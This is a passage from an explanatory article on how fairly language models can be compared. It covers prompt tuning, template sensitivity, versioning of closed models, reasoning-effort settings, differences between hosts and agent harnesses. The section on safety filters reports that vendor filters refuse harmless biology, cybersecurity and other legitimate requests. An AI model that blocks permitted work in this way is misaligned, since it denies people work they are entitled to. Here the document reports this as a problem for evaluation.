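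This weakens the study as an argument for a separate prompt for each model, since a better common prompt was enough to change the order in its main reversals. o3 Mini reasons before it answers whatever the prompt, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the study ran without its reasoning mode, had to be told to. Once both received the same step-by-step prompt, Claude led. That prompt also produced the study's other main reversals, in which Claude overtook o3 Mini on MedCalc-Bench and GPT-4o overtook Gemini 2.0 Flash on GSM8K.

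The overall ranking was also much more stable than at SAP. Kendall's tau between HELM's rankings and those with each model's best prompt, calculated from the published scores, averages 0.75 across the seven benchmarks. Ranking the models by their average score leaves all six in the same places. Tuning helped the smallest model more. On IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, Qwen3 4B scored 65.4% with the plain prompt, 75.3% with step-by-step reasoning and 78.8% with an optimised prompt.

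Most of today's leading models no longer depend on the prompt for this reasoning. It is always on in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 and in GPT-6 Astra, so these models already include the gain that made the most difference in 2025. In Aali and colleagues' results, o3 Mini gained 2.3 points on average from its best prompting method, while the other models gained between 4.8 and 12.6.

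### Newer models on chess puzzles

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez et al., October 2026) provides some evidence on newer models. The study used 1,118 chess puzzles, half for tuning and half for testing. Every model started with the same one-sentence instruction to find the best move, plus the position and a list of legal moves. The researchers applied six optimisers to eight models, running each search three times where possible. Jev 1.13, which picks from the list of moves instead of writing text, could not use one of the optimisers.

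| Model | Starting prompt | Best optimiser | Cost per 1,000 calls before tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 31.9% | 32.7% | $1.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | no gain | $1.92 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 33.9% | $0.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | 16.3% | $0.56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | 12.3% | $0.71 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5% | 10.4% | $0.23 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3% | 9.3% | $0.04 |
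| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8% | 5.9% | $0.07 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite rose from third place to first, and the other models kept their order, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.86. Gemini leads GPT-5.6 Luna by 2.2 points and Muse Spark by only 1.1. The lead over Muse Spark is about the same as the standard deviation between runs for either model, so the top place is uncertain. The table shows the optimiser that scored best on the test puzzles for each model, which slightly inflates the tuned scores.

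A buyer may care more about the price. Before tuning, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite cost about a tenth as much per call as the two models it overtook. Tuning therefore gave it roughly their accuracy at a much lower price, even though longer prompts raised its costs somewhat. Choosing a stronger model made a far bigger difference than tuning. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which the researchers used as the optimiser, solved 55.4% of the puzzles with the starting prompt, at $9.16 per 1,000 calls.

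Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's gain probably has little to do with the optimiser also being a Gemini model, though it might have written better prompts for its own family. Two of the six methods use no separate optimiser model and only add examples that the tested model solved itself. They raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite to 32.4% and 33.2%, most of the way to its best score. The same kind of prompt harmed GPT-5.6 Luna, whose score fell to 23.2% with one of these methods.

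Prompt searches also gave different results from run to run. Three runs of one optimiser on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which is enough to cast doubt on some of the rank changes in SAP's single runs.

Lesort and colleagues then tested prompts tuned for one model on the others. Of 49 such combinations, 31 raised the average score, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged. The prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite lowered the scores of five of the seven other models, so using it as the common template would have favoured that model. The prompt tuned for Jev 1.13 raised the scores of all seven others. Evidently, some prompts contain generally useful advice, while others depend on how one particular model behaves.

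The gains on puzzles did not clearly extend to games. The researchers had three of the improved models play up to ten moves from various openings against a chess engine, and found no statistically significant improvement in the average quality of their moves. A buyer who tunes the prompt on a benchmark that only resembles the real job could also find that the gains do not clearly extend to that job.

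The models in this study were mostly inexpensive, and the researchers set reasoning to low where they could, so the results are weak evidence about the most capable models at full effort. But they show that tuning can still change the ranking of models released in 2026, though it often changes nothing.

### What counts as equal effort

All of this depends on giving each model equal effort, which could mean equal trials, equal money or equal hours of expert work.

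Equal trials means that every model gets the same number of proposed prompts and the same validation questions. This rule is the easiest to check, because an evaluator can publish the settings and logs of the search, but it doesn't guarantee that each model gets equally close to its best performance. When DeepSeek V4 Pro used the prompt tuned for Jev 1.13, it solved 17.6% of the chess puzzles, more than the 16.3% it averaged with the best optimiser run on DeepSeek V4 Pro itself. The optimiser may also be better at tuning prompts for one vendor's models than for another's, as Model E's trouble with GPT-4o's prompt suggests.

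Giving every model the same tuning budget in dollars favours cheap models. At the chess study's starting prices, $10 would buy about 59,000 calls to Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite but only about 5,200 to GPT-5.6 Luna. An equal budget might suit a buyer with very little money, but in most cases tuning is a small, one-time cost. None of Aali and colleagues' optimisation runs cost more than $10, and the whole chess study cost about $800. The price of running the model afterwards matters more, and an evaluator can report it separately so that it doesn't affect how well each model is tuned. Optimised prompts can raise that price. In Aali and colleagues' study, they added about 1,800 tokens (pieces of words) to every question, while the step-by-step prompt added 164.

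Spending the same number of expert hours on each model's prompt comes closest to what companies do, since an engineer's time usually costs more than the calls to the model. But an engineer who has worked with Claude for two years will get more out of an hour with Claude than an hour with Gemini. Nobody else can repeat the work exactly, and a reader cannot tell whether the engineer tried equally hard on every model.

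The best default for a published comparison is to give every model the same number of prompt-tuning trials. The evaluator should fix that number in advance, count failed attempts and start every model from the same short prompt. A long prompt developed on one vendor's model would give that model an advantage. Each search should also run several times, with optimisers from at least two vendors or with methods that need no separate optimiser model. Keeping the starting prompt among the candidates limits the harm from a bad search, although a small validation set can still lead to the wrong choice.

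The number of trials should also be close to what the buyer will run. A model that wins after 24 proposals may not win after two, or after a specialist has spent a month on the prompt, so it helps to publish the score with the starting prompt next to the tuned score. On the chess puzzles, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite needed tuning to reach first place, whereas none of the optimisers improved GPT-5.6 Luna's starting score.

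## The case for testing many prompts and reporting the spread

Whether an evaluator uses a standard prompt or tunes one for each model, each model's score usually comes from a single prompt. A third view is that any one template is only a sample of the many that reasonable people might write for the same task, so a score from one template has a sample size of one, however many questions it covers. On this view, an evaluator should test every model with the same sample of templates and report each model's average, the range of its scores and how often the ranking changes between templates.

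### From one format to hundreds

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) argued for reporting a model's range of scores across prompt formats. They varied only the formatting of each prompt, such as the capital letters in a label like "Passage", the punctuation after it and the spacing between parts. They tried ten formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, mainly with Llama 2 and Falcon models. The median gap between a model's scores with its best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and Llama 2 13B had a gap of 76 points on one task.

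They also checked how often changing the format reversed a comparison between Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B. When one model led by at least two points with one format, the other led by at least two points with a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions, so an evaluator who had seen only one of them would have had no reason to doubt it.

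In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) varied the wording of the instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the new versions and human annotators removed the faulty ones, which left about 240 templates per task for LMentry, a set of simple word puzzles, and 175 for BIG-bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks. The researchers tested 16 open-weight models on LMentry and the 11 largest of them on BIG-bench Hard.

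Kendall's W measures how closely the templates' rankings of the models agree. It is 1 if every template ranks the models identically and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. With this many templates, it almost equals the average Spearman's rho between pairs of rankings. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the ten LMentry tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on the 15 BIG-bench Hard tasks. Every BIG-bench Hard template included an example of the answer format, which may partly explain the better agreement. Some prompt sensitivity may come from the scoring and not the models, as *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues.

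Mizrahi and colleagues also report that 15 of the 25 tasks had a pair of templates with a negative Kendall's tau. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 200 templates form almost 20,000 pairs and each template was run on only 100 questions. A few negative values could arise by chance.

### Estimating 100 templates for the price of two

Running 100 templates in full takes 100 times as much computation as running one. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, a method that reduces this computation. For a single model, PromptEval uses a grid with a row for each template and a column for each question. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so 100 templates make about 1.4 million cells. PromptEval runs the model on about 2% of them and predicts the rest.

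It picks the cells at random, but keeps the number of questions per template and the number of templates per question roughly equal. It then fits a formula to the right and wrong answers:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here *a* measures how well the template works for this model and *b* measures how hard the question is. A template with *a* = 1 has a 73% chance of producing a correct answer on a question with *b* = 0, and a 27% chance on one with *b* = 2. This is the Rasch model from educational testing, with templates in place of students. The Rasch model uses results from every template to estimate how hard the questions are, so a template that happened to draw hard questions is not penalised for it.

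The estimated score of a template combines the real answers with the predictions:

estimated score = (correct answers observed + predicted probabilities for the untested questions) / number of questions

Suppose a model answers 20 of 1,000 questions with one template and gets 14 right, and the formula predicts an average accuracy of 65% on the other 980. The estimate is (14 + 637) / 1,000 = 65.1%, whereas the 20 answers alone would give 70%. Sorting the estimates for all 100 templates gives the distribution. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve and the 5th percentile as what a novice might get.

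Because the evaluator fits the formula separately for each model, a template can still suit one model and not another. But the simplest version assumes that, for a given model, a better template helps on every question alike. The proof that the estimates converge on the true values also holds only if the formula is correct. In tests against complete results, PromptEval's errors were much smaller than those from averaging the same sampled answers, and 200 answers were often enough to estimate the median well, though the extreme percentiles required more.

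The researchers also ran 15 open-weight models on MMLU with 100 templates. Within a single subject, most models' best and worst templates were around ten points apart on average. When scores were averaged over all 57 subjects, the differences were much smaller, and Llama 3 70B Instruct came first with every template. An evaluator who ranks models on one narrow subject therefore has more reason to sample templates than one who ranks them on all of MMLU.

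### Two studies from 2026

Newer evidence on how much prompts matter seems to conflict. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made 15 kinds of change to benchmark prompts, including typos, paraphrases and strings of five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end. A single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public administration, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of prompt mattered far less than the choice of model.

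The 63% figure includes any change in the order, even a swap between two nearly equal models. The table shows some Brittlebench scores, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Original | Typos | Quotation marks | Spaces | Free paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 74.0% | 76.9% | 76.1% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 70.0% | 62.0% | 78.5% | 78.1% |
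| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 71.8% | 75.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 58.9% | 59.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 57.6% | 54.2% | 58.4% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 34.2% | 21.9% | 39.9% | 46.7% |

Typos lowered every model's average score by between seven and ten points but did not change the ranking. Quotation marks put Qwen3 4B ahead of Qwen3 8B, spaces put Qwen3 8B in first place, and the paraphrase reversed the two 70B Llama models. Six of the 15 changes altered the ranking, each by swapping one pair of neighbouring models. Every Qwen model stayed ahead of every Llama model, and Llama 3.1 8B was always last by at least 16 points.

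Rankings on individual benchmarks were less stable. With line breaks at each end of the prompt, Spearman's rho between the original and new rankings averaged only 0.63. If six models swapped places in three neighbouring pairs, rho would be 0.83, so some models must have moved more than one place. But Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so they could not separate the effect of the prompt from variation between runs.

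Dalerci and colleagues tested 15 models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on summaries of 850 EU legal documents. They used a generic prompt, the benchmark's usual prompt and a more specific one that asked for four sections. On a scale from 0 to 1, a typical model's score varied by 0.034 across the prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. The top and bottom groups of models remained separate with every prompt.

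In the same data, Kendall's tau between two prompts averaged 0.68, which means that about 17 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. Some models moved by up to seven places. No two prompts gave the same ranking, so by Brittlebench's measure the ranking changed in 100% of cases. The 15 models' scores spanned 0.242, so adjacent models were on average only 0.017 apart, half the amount by which a typical model's score varied with the prompt.

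The 14% figure also depends on the study's design. A range grows with the number of prompts, and if the scores from these three were random draws from a bell curve, ten prompts would give a range nearly twice as wide. But part of the range came from better prompts raising scores across models, which does not change the models' ranking.

Both studies therefore show that models swap places only when their scores are close. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) found the same in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, where paraphrasing the questions lowered scores but left the ranking of 34 models fairly stable. The models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, so most pairs were far apart. Changing which questions a benchmark contains has a similar effect. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026), the rankings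 on MMLU-Pro had a Kendall's tau of 0.92 after half the questions were removed, but 47% of the pairs that had been within one point of each other changed order.

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared three prompting strategies and found that prompts, including their interaction with models, accounted for little variance compared with other sources. This suggests that large differences between models don't depend much on the prompt, but changing the prompt could still swap the ranking of two nearly equal models.

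### How many templates are enough

The number of templates a comparison needs depends on the model-by-prompt interaction, which a shared template does not cancel. If the interactions have a standard deviation of *s* points and are independent between models and templates, then with *k* templates:

prompt-related standard error of the difference = *s* × √2 / √*k*

With *s* = 3, one template gives 3 × 1.41 = 4.2 points, and ten give 4.2 / 3.16 = 1.3 points. If the interactions also follow a bell curve, the chance of ranking two models in the wrong order is as follows.

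| True gap between the models | 1 template | 3 templates | 10 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 41% | 34% | 23% |
| 3 points | 24% | 11% | 1% |
| 5 points | 12% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 10 points | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

This accounts for both of the 2026 results. Suppose six models are spaced three points apart. Each of the five neighbouring pairs has a 24% chance of appearing in the wrong order on a single template, so the chance of at least one error in the ranking is over 70%. But the first and last models are 15 points apart and would swap places on only about one template in 5,000.

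Ten templates still leave a 95% margin of about 2.6 points, which is too wide to settle some comparisons. Reducing it to one point would take about 70 templates. These figures exclude the error from using a limited number of questions, which more templates cannot remove.

An evaluator doesn't need to know *s* in advance. They can calculate the gap between two models on each template, take the standard deviation of those gaps and divide it by √*k*. In Brittlebench's published averages, Claude Opus 4.5 led GPT-5, the only other closed model, under all 15 changes, by between 2.7 and 10.0 points. The mean lead was 7.3 points and the standard deviation was 2.2, so *s* was about 1.6. A single template would probably have identified the leader, but the lead could have looked almost four times as large on one template as on another. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the size of the lead is weak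 evidence of how the two models compare at full effort.

A standard deviation calculated from three or four templates is very uncertain. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* recommends six to ten, which is a sensible minimum when the leading models are close. The tutorial's simulated example also suggests adding new prompts before repeating runs. Running the same prompt five times instead of once raised the reliability coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78, while running four prompts once each raised it to 0.84 with fewer calls.

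### Which templates to include

The calculation assumes that the templates are independent draws, but paraphrases written by one language model may not be. If a model's interactions with any two templates have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error with ten templates is 3.1 points instead of 1.3, and adding more templates cannot bring it below 3.0. The evaluator would not see this in the results, because near-identical templates produce similar scores, which would make the spread look small.

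Many of the studies have this weakness. GPT-4o mini wrote all the paraphrases for Lunardi and colleagues and was also one of the 34 models they tested. In Brittlebench, GPT-4o's paraphrases lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by less than half a point. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model may standardise the wording and so make the questions easier, or that models may do better on text written by models. But the paraphrases lowered GPT-5's score by between 4.6 and 5.7 points. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), replacing words with synonyms substantially lowered average accuracy on MMLU, more than changing the sentence structure did. How sensitive a model appears therefore depends partly on how the evaluator produces the variants.

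Some evidence suggests that machine-written templates are good enough. Mizrahi and colleagues found that leaving in the faulty machine-written paraphrases hardly affected the rankings. They also repeated their analysis on 14 other tasks with 7 to 12 instructions written by people, and Kendall's W again varied widely, from 0.32 to 0.91. This shows only that people's wordings also change rankings, not that one model's paraphrases cover the range of what people write.

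A better sample would combine templates written by several people with paraphrases from more than one vendor's model. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* recommends varying features that should not matter, such as the order of the instructions, the role given to the model and the output format. It also recommends having two experts confirm that the task is unchanged. The variants should be plausible. Few people would put five quotation marks at each end of a prompt, so Brittlebench's least stable rankings are more relevant to software that passes on messy text than to an ordinary benchmark.

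When a model judges the answers, its grading prompt is another template to vary. Maia Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini 100 versions of its grading prompt, and 36% of them changed the ranking of four similar models. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rankings from different wordings of a prompt for judging answers to reading questions agreed only weakly, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.18.

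### Whom the average describes

An average over prompt templates may not reflect the results any user gets. On LMentry's rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first place at 74% with their best templates, but averaged only 17% and 15% over all templates. A company that had found the best template would get results well above the average, while someone typing a quick request would be unlikely to reach 74%.

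Mizrahi and colleagues therefore recommend different figures for different readers. A company building a model into one product should compare each model's score with its best template, checked on new questions, while a developer describing a new model should report its average score across templates. The average is also a reasonable summary for a chat user who words each request differently, if the sampled templates resemble what such users write. The 5th percentile is more useful for someone who cannot tolerate occasional failures.

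Identifying the best template is harder than estimating the average score across templates. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried 20 prompts on three small open-weight models, using five different random samples of questions. Even with 200 questions per sample, the prompt that ranked first most often did so in only one to three of the five samples. Rankings changed mostly among prompts with similar average scores, so picking the wrong one may make little difference to the score.

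### Paying for more templates

Running ten templates in HELM's 2022 evaluation would have cost about $380,000 in fees for commercial models alone. A simpler alternative to PromptEval is to divide the questions among the templates. With 1,000 questions and ten templates, an evaluator would use each template on 100 randomly chosen questions and keep the same pairings for every model. This requires the same number of calls as a single template, and it reduces the prompt-related error in the average almost as much as running every template on every question.

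Mizrahi and colleagues used a version of this approach for four OpenAI models, picking a random template for each question and repeating the process 20 times. But 100 questions give only a rough score for each template, so much of the apparent spread between templates will be noise from the questions. An evaluator who wants the range as well as the average needs PromptEval or more calls. If two models are 15 points apart, neither PromptEval nor extra calls are likely to change their order, and the money is better spent on pairs with closer scores.

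## Whether closed commercial models can be compared at all

Testing many templates covers only the part of a request that the evaluator writes. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through its vendor's service, where the vendor controls everything else and rarely discloses all of it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) concludes that evaluators can compare closed models "only in principle", because current services do not meet the necessary conditions.

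They accept some uses of closed models. If a closed model solves a problem once, that proves some system can solve it, and mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how the model found it. They object to claims that go beyond the runs themselves, such as that one model is better than another.

### Versions that change or disappear

A ranking of language models stays useful only while the names in it refer to the same systems. Michaelov and colleagues call this the versioning problem. They cite a test of whether models can recognise prime numbers, in which updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023 changed the results by as much as 60%. This is an extreme case on a narrow task, so it is weak evidence of how much a typical update changes results.

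Vendors still change models that are already in use. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company fixed a bug three days later that had made both models worse at understanding images. It kept the same model names and advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI also offers the name chat-latest, which points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. The company switched that name to a new version in June, August and October 2026.

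OpenAI gives some models dated names, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, so that developers can keep using one snapshot. But it also retires snapshots, and it plans to shut down the November 13, 2025 snapshot of GPT-5.1 on April 1, 2027, less than 17 months after its date. After that, nobody will be able to repeat a study that used it.

The software around a model can also change. Anthropic updated the biology filter on its Claude Fable models on August 6, 2026, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The update reached Anthropic's apps and developer platform first, and cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock were to follow. In the meantime, the same model name referred to different systems depending on where the evaluator bought access.

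Michaelov and colleagues want vendors to let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable time and give assurances that users can trust. They know of no vendor that does this. Until one does, they advise researchers to report the approximate version and the date of each run, so that readers at least know when not to expect the same behaviour.

### Which part of the system earned the score

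A commercial service may combine a language model with a hidden system prompt, web search, filters and a memory of earlier chats. If one service beats another, the evaluator cannot tell whether the language model or some other component made the difference. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit-assignment problem. Their example is a system with a calculator, which does better at arithmetic than its language model does alone. They see no reliable way to avoid this problem when comparing today's closed models.

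The problem is worst for chat products, where the vendor writes the system prompt and chooses which tools are on. Evaluators who use the vendor's API (its interface for developers) can usually write their own system prompt and leave out tools such as web search. This removes some of the hidden components, but the vendor's filters remain, and evaluators cannot confirm that they are the only hidden component left.

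Michaelov and colleagues also count hidden reasoning as a possible addition to a language model, which is debatable. Open-weight models such as gpt-oss also reason before they answer, and they learned to do so in training, so it makes more sense to treat their reasoning as part of the model.

### The buyer's reply

A company choosing a model for customer service buys the whole system, including its filters and hidden prompts. It needs to know which system does the job better, but it doesn't need to know why. Michaelov and colleagues partly concede this, writing that evaluators could compare closed models as complete commercial products if vendors kept versions stable and the evaluators drew no conclusions about why the products differed.

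A dated comparison remains an accurate record of what two products did, even if both change later. Updates affect only how long the result remains a good guide. A buyer can check whether it still is by rerunning part of the test before signing a contract and whenever the vendor announces a change.

| Claim | Michaelov and colleagues | A buyer's dated comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Some system can do this task | Supported | Supported |
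| A beat B in these runs on this date | Supported, for those runs only | Supported |
| A will beat B next month | Unsupported without stable versions | Reasonable if the lead is large, but needs retesting |
| A contains a better language model than B | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| A won because of how its vendor trained it | Unsupported | Unsupported |

The disagreement is about whether today's results will still hold next month. Michaelov and colleagues are right that a vendor could change a product overnight, but that doesn't make past results worthless. A 15-point lead would survive many updates that could erase a two-point lead, so the buyer's reply seems right for a purchase.

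The reply does not help researchers who test commercial products and draw conclusions about language models or training methods. It also requires the buyer to specify which product is meant, because the same model can behave differently in the vendor's app, through its API and on a cloud service. A test of one may not reliably predict how the others behave.

### Reasoning effort

Sending the same text to every model still leaves many settings unequal. The most important is probably reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers. The defaults below come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, from OpenAI and from Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 3 series.

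| Model | Default effort | Can developers turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | High | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | No |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | No |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Medium | Not with certainty |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Minimal | Not with certainty |

An evaluator who doesn't set the effort level would compare Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort with GPT-6.1 Sol at medium. Anthropic warns of the same problem between its own models. A developer who switches from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 without setting the effort gets one effort level higher, and the only signs are changes in cost, speed and quality of results.

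Each vendor decides what "high" means, so setting every model to "high" only guarantees that the labels match. Setting each model to its maximum shows what it can do when price is not a constraint. A buyer would learn more by running each model at several levels and comparing the scores at the price they expect to pay.

Companies that resell access to models can also change the effort setting. OpenRouter, which offers many vendors' models through one interface, ignored its standard effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models until June 22, 2026, although developers could set the effort through another parameter. Vercel, which runs a similar service, translates "low" as low and every other level as high for the Gemini 3 models, unless the developer uses Google's own setting. Google Cloud's *Get started with Gemini 3* describes a translation layer that keeps "medium" as medium. Two evaluators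 could therefore send Gemini the same prompt and request the same effort but test it at different levels.

### Token limits, temperature and roles

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may produce. Claude Fable 5.2's hidden reasoning counts towards this limit, so a low limit can stop the model before it starts writing its answer. If that happens on 10% of the questions, the model cannot score above 90%.

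A prompt template that worked for an earlier model can fail on a newer one. Claude Fable 5.1 usually followed an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating", but in Anthropic's tests such an instruction did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above. With the same template and token limit, the newer model could therefore use up its tokens on reasoning and return nothing where the older one would have answered. Setting a generous limit for every model avoids this problem, though it allows some models to use many more tokens than others.

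Vendors' rules on temperature prevent evaluators from using the same temperature for GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini 3 models, and they also affect Claude. Anthropic tells developers to leave the setting out for Fable 5.2, and its API rejects some values with an error, which at least alerts the evaluator. OpenRouter accepts a temperature for Claude Opus 4.7 but ignores it, so a researcher could report a temperature of zero that had no effect.

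Vendors' APIs also take standing instructions in different ways. Anthropic's API takes them in a separate system field, while a GPT-5 example from Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on Azure, puts them in a "developer" message. Evaluators can put the same sentence in both places, but they cannot assume it will influence both models equally.

Some templates will not run on certain models. One common technique is to write the first few words of the model's reply so that it continues in the right format. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects this, as well as requests that force it to use a tool.

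OpenAI's restrictions could distort a comparison less visibly. GPT-6 Astra can use tools only through the newer Responses API. GPT-6 Luna can also use them through the older Chat Completions API, but only with its reasoning switched off. On tasks that need tools, a harness that still relies on Chat Completions would therefore test GPT-6 Luna without its reasoning and could not give GPT-6 Astra any tools.

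### Safety filters and a substitute model

Vendors also run automatic filters alongside their strongest models. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five grounds on which its filters can decline a request: cyberattacks, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract a model's reasoning, and other harms. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work can set off all of these filters except the reasoning one. The filters on its Fable models block so many biology questions that Anthropic does not recommend these models for professional biology research. OpenAI's cybersecurity and biology filters on GPT-5.6 also sometimes block legitimate work.

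The reasoning filter affects the choice of prompt template. A prompt can trigger it by asking the model to fill in a reasoning section before its answer or to include a reasoning field in structured output. Evaluators have often used such layouts to make models work step by step, and working step by step brought most of the improvement in Aali and colleagues' study of older models. With a current Claude model, the same layout may result in a refusal, though Anthropic still allows prompts that ask for a short explanation of the answer.

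In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, a refused request typically scores zero. The institute's *Fallbacks* warns that this makes a refusal look the same as a real failure, and describes an option that reports an error instead.

When a filter declines a request to Fable, Anthropic can pass the request to another model, which it calls a fallback. This happens by default in the Claude apps, but developers have to switch it on in the API. Claude Opus 5 takes over on biology and AI development, and Claude Opus 4.8 on cyberattacks. Later requests in the same conversation can then go straight to the substitute for about an hour. The response always names the model that answered, but an evaluator who doesn't check may credit Fable with answers from Opus.

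Suppose Fable would answer 90 of 100 questions correctly without a filter, but a filter blocks ten of the questions. Fable gets 81 of the other 90 right, and Opus would get seven of the blocked ten right.

| What the evaluator measures | Score |
|---|---|
| Fable with no filter (unobservable) | 90 |
| API without a fallback, refusals scored as wrong | 81 |
| App, or API with the fallback switched on | 88 |

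A rival that scores 85 would beat Fable through the plain API and lose to it in the app. Both results would be correct for the product tested. A researcher who wants to know what the Fable model itself can do needs the figure in the first row, which nobody outside Anthropic can measure. Michaelov and colleagues' objection applies fully to this researcher, but a buyer only has to test the version they plan to use.

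### One open-weight model at eleven hosts

Open weights solve part of the problem because evaluators can download a fixed copy of the model and run it without a vendor's filters or hidden prompts. But large models need expensive hardware, so many evaluators pay a host to run them.

In August 2025, Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 11 hosts on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. It ran the test 32 times at each host and requested high reasoning effort. Willison (2025) reported median scores from 36.7% to 93.3% in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, and added the revised results five days later.

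| Host | First results | August 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% |

One problem is worth 3.3 points, so Parasail was one problem behind the leaders and CompactifAI was 17 behind. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed versions of open-weight models and had advertised that they kept their original accuracy. Willison thought the compression helped explain the low score.

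Azure was running an old version of vLLM, a program for serving language models, that ignored the effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort. An engineer at Microsoft confirmed the cause, and Azure's score rose by 13.3 points after the fix. Groq's score also rose to 93.3% after fixes. Willison found no explanation for Amazon's low score, which fell by one problem in the revised results. OpenAI has since published a test that lets hosts check whether they are running gpt-oss correctly.

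Michaelov and colleagues suggest paid hosting as a cheaper way to use open-weight models and write that it resolves the versioning problem. These results weaken that recommendation. Azure's score changed by four problems within days, although it served the same weights under the same name throughout, so keeping the weights fixed is not enough to fix the version. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that hardware, software and compression affect results, and they advise researchers to report these details.

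Open weights have an important advantage, because an evaluator can compare hosts and find a fault at one of them. If only Azure had offered gpt-oss-120b, the 80% it scored there would have looked like the model's true score. With a closed model, a similar fault at the vendor might go unnoticed unless the vendor announced it, as OpenAI did with its image bug.

### The harness takes the place of the template

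When a model works as an agent, the evaluator has to standardise much more than the opening prompt. The harness sends the task to the model, which may reply with a request to open a file or run a command. The harness carries out the request and returns the result, and this repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit. At each step, the harness determines which tools the model has, how much of the earlier work it can still see and what happens after an error. A harness can therefore suit one model better than another, just as a template can, but in many more ways.

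In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) ran several existing harnesses, unmodified, on four sets of tasks. These are the results for the two that they later used to compare models.

| Tasks | Model | opencode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (questions about business documents) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.7% | 73.4% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed collection) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43.4% | 70.1% |
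| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | Grok Build 0.1 | 60.7% | 36.4% |
| GAIA (questions for a general assistant) | GPT-5.4 mini | 46.9% | 17.2% |

The choice of harness changed DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 27 points on BrowseComp-Plus but made almost no difference on OfficeQA. The name of a harness does not identify it completely. A version of opencode built from source code and connected to the model in a different way scored only 38.0% on Terminal-Bench, largely because it was slower and ran out of time on 45 of 111 attempts, compared with nine for the standard version.

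Their main experiment tested how well five models could improve an agent's harness. Each model received a simple agent, edited its code, tried out the changes within a fixed budget and submitted a final version. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved:

gain = (final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

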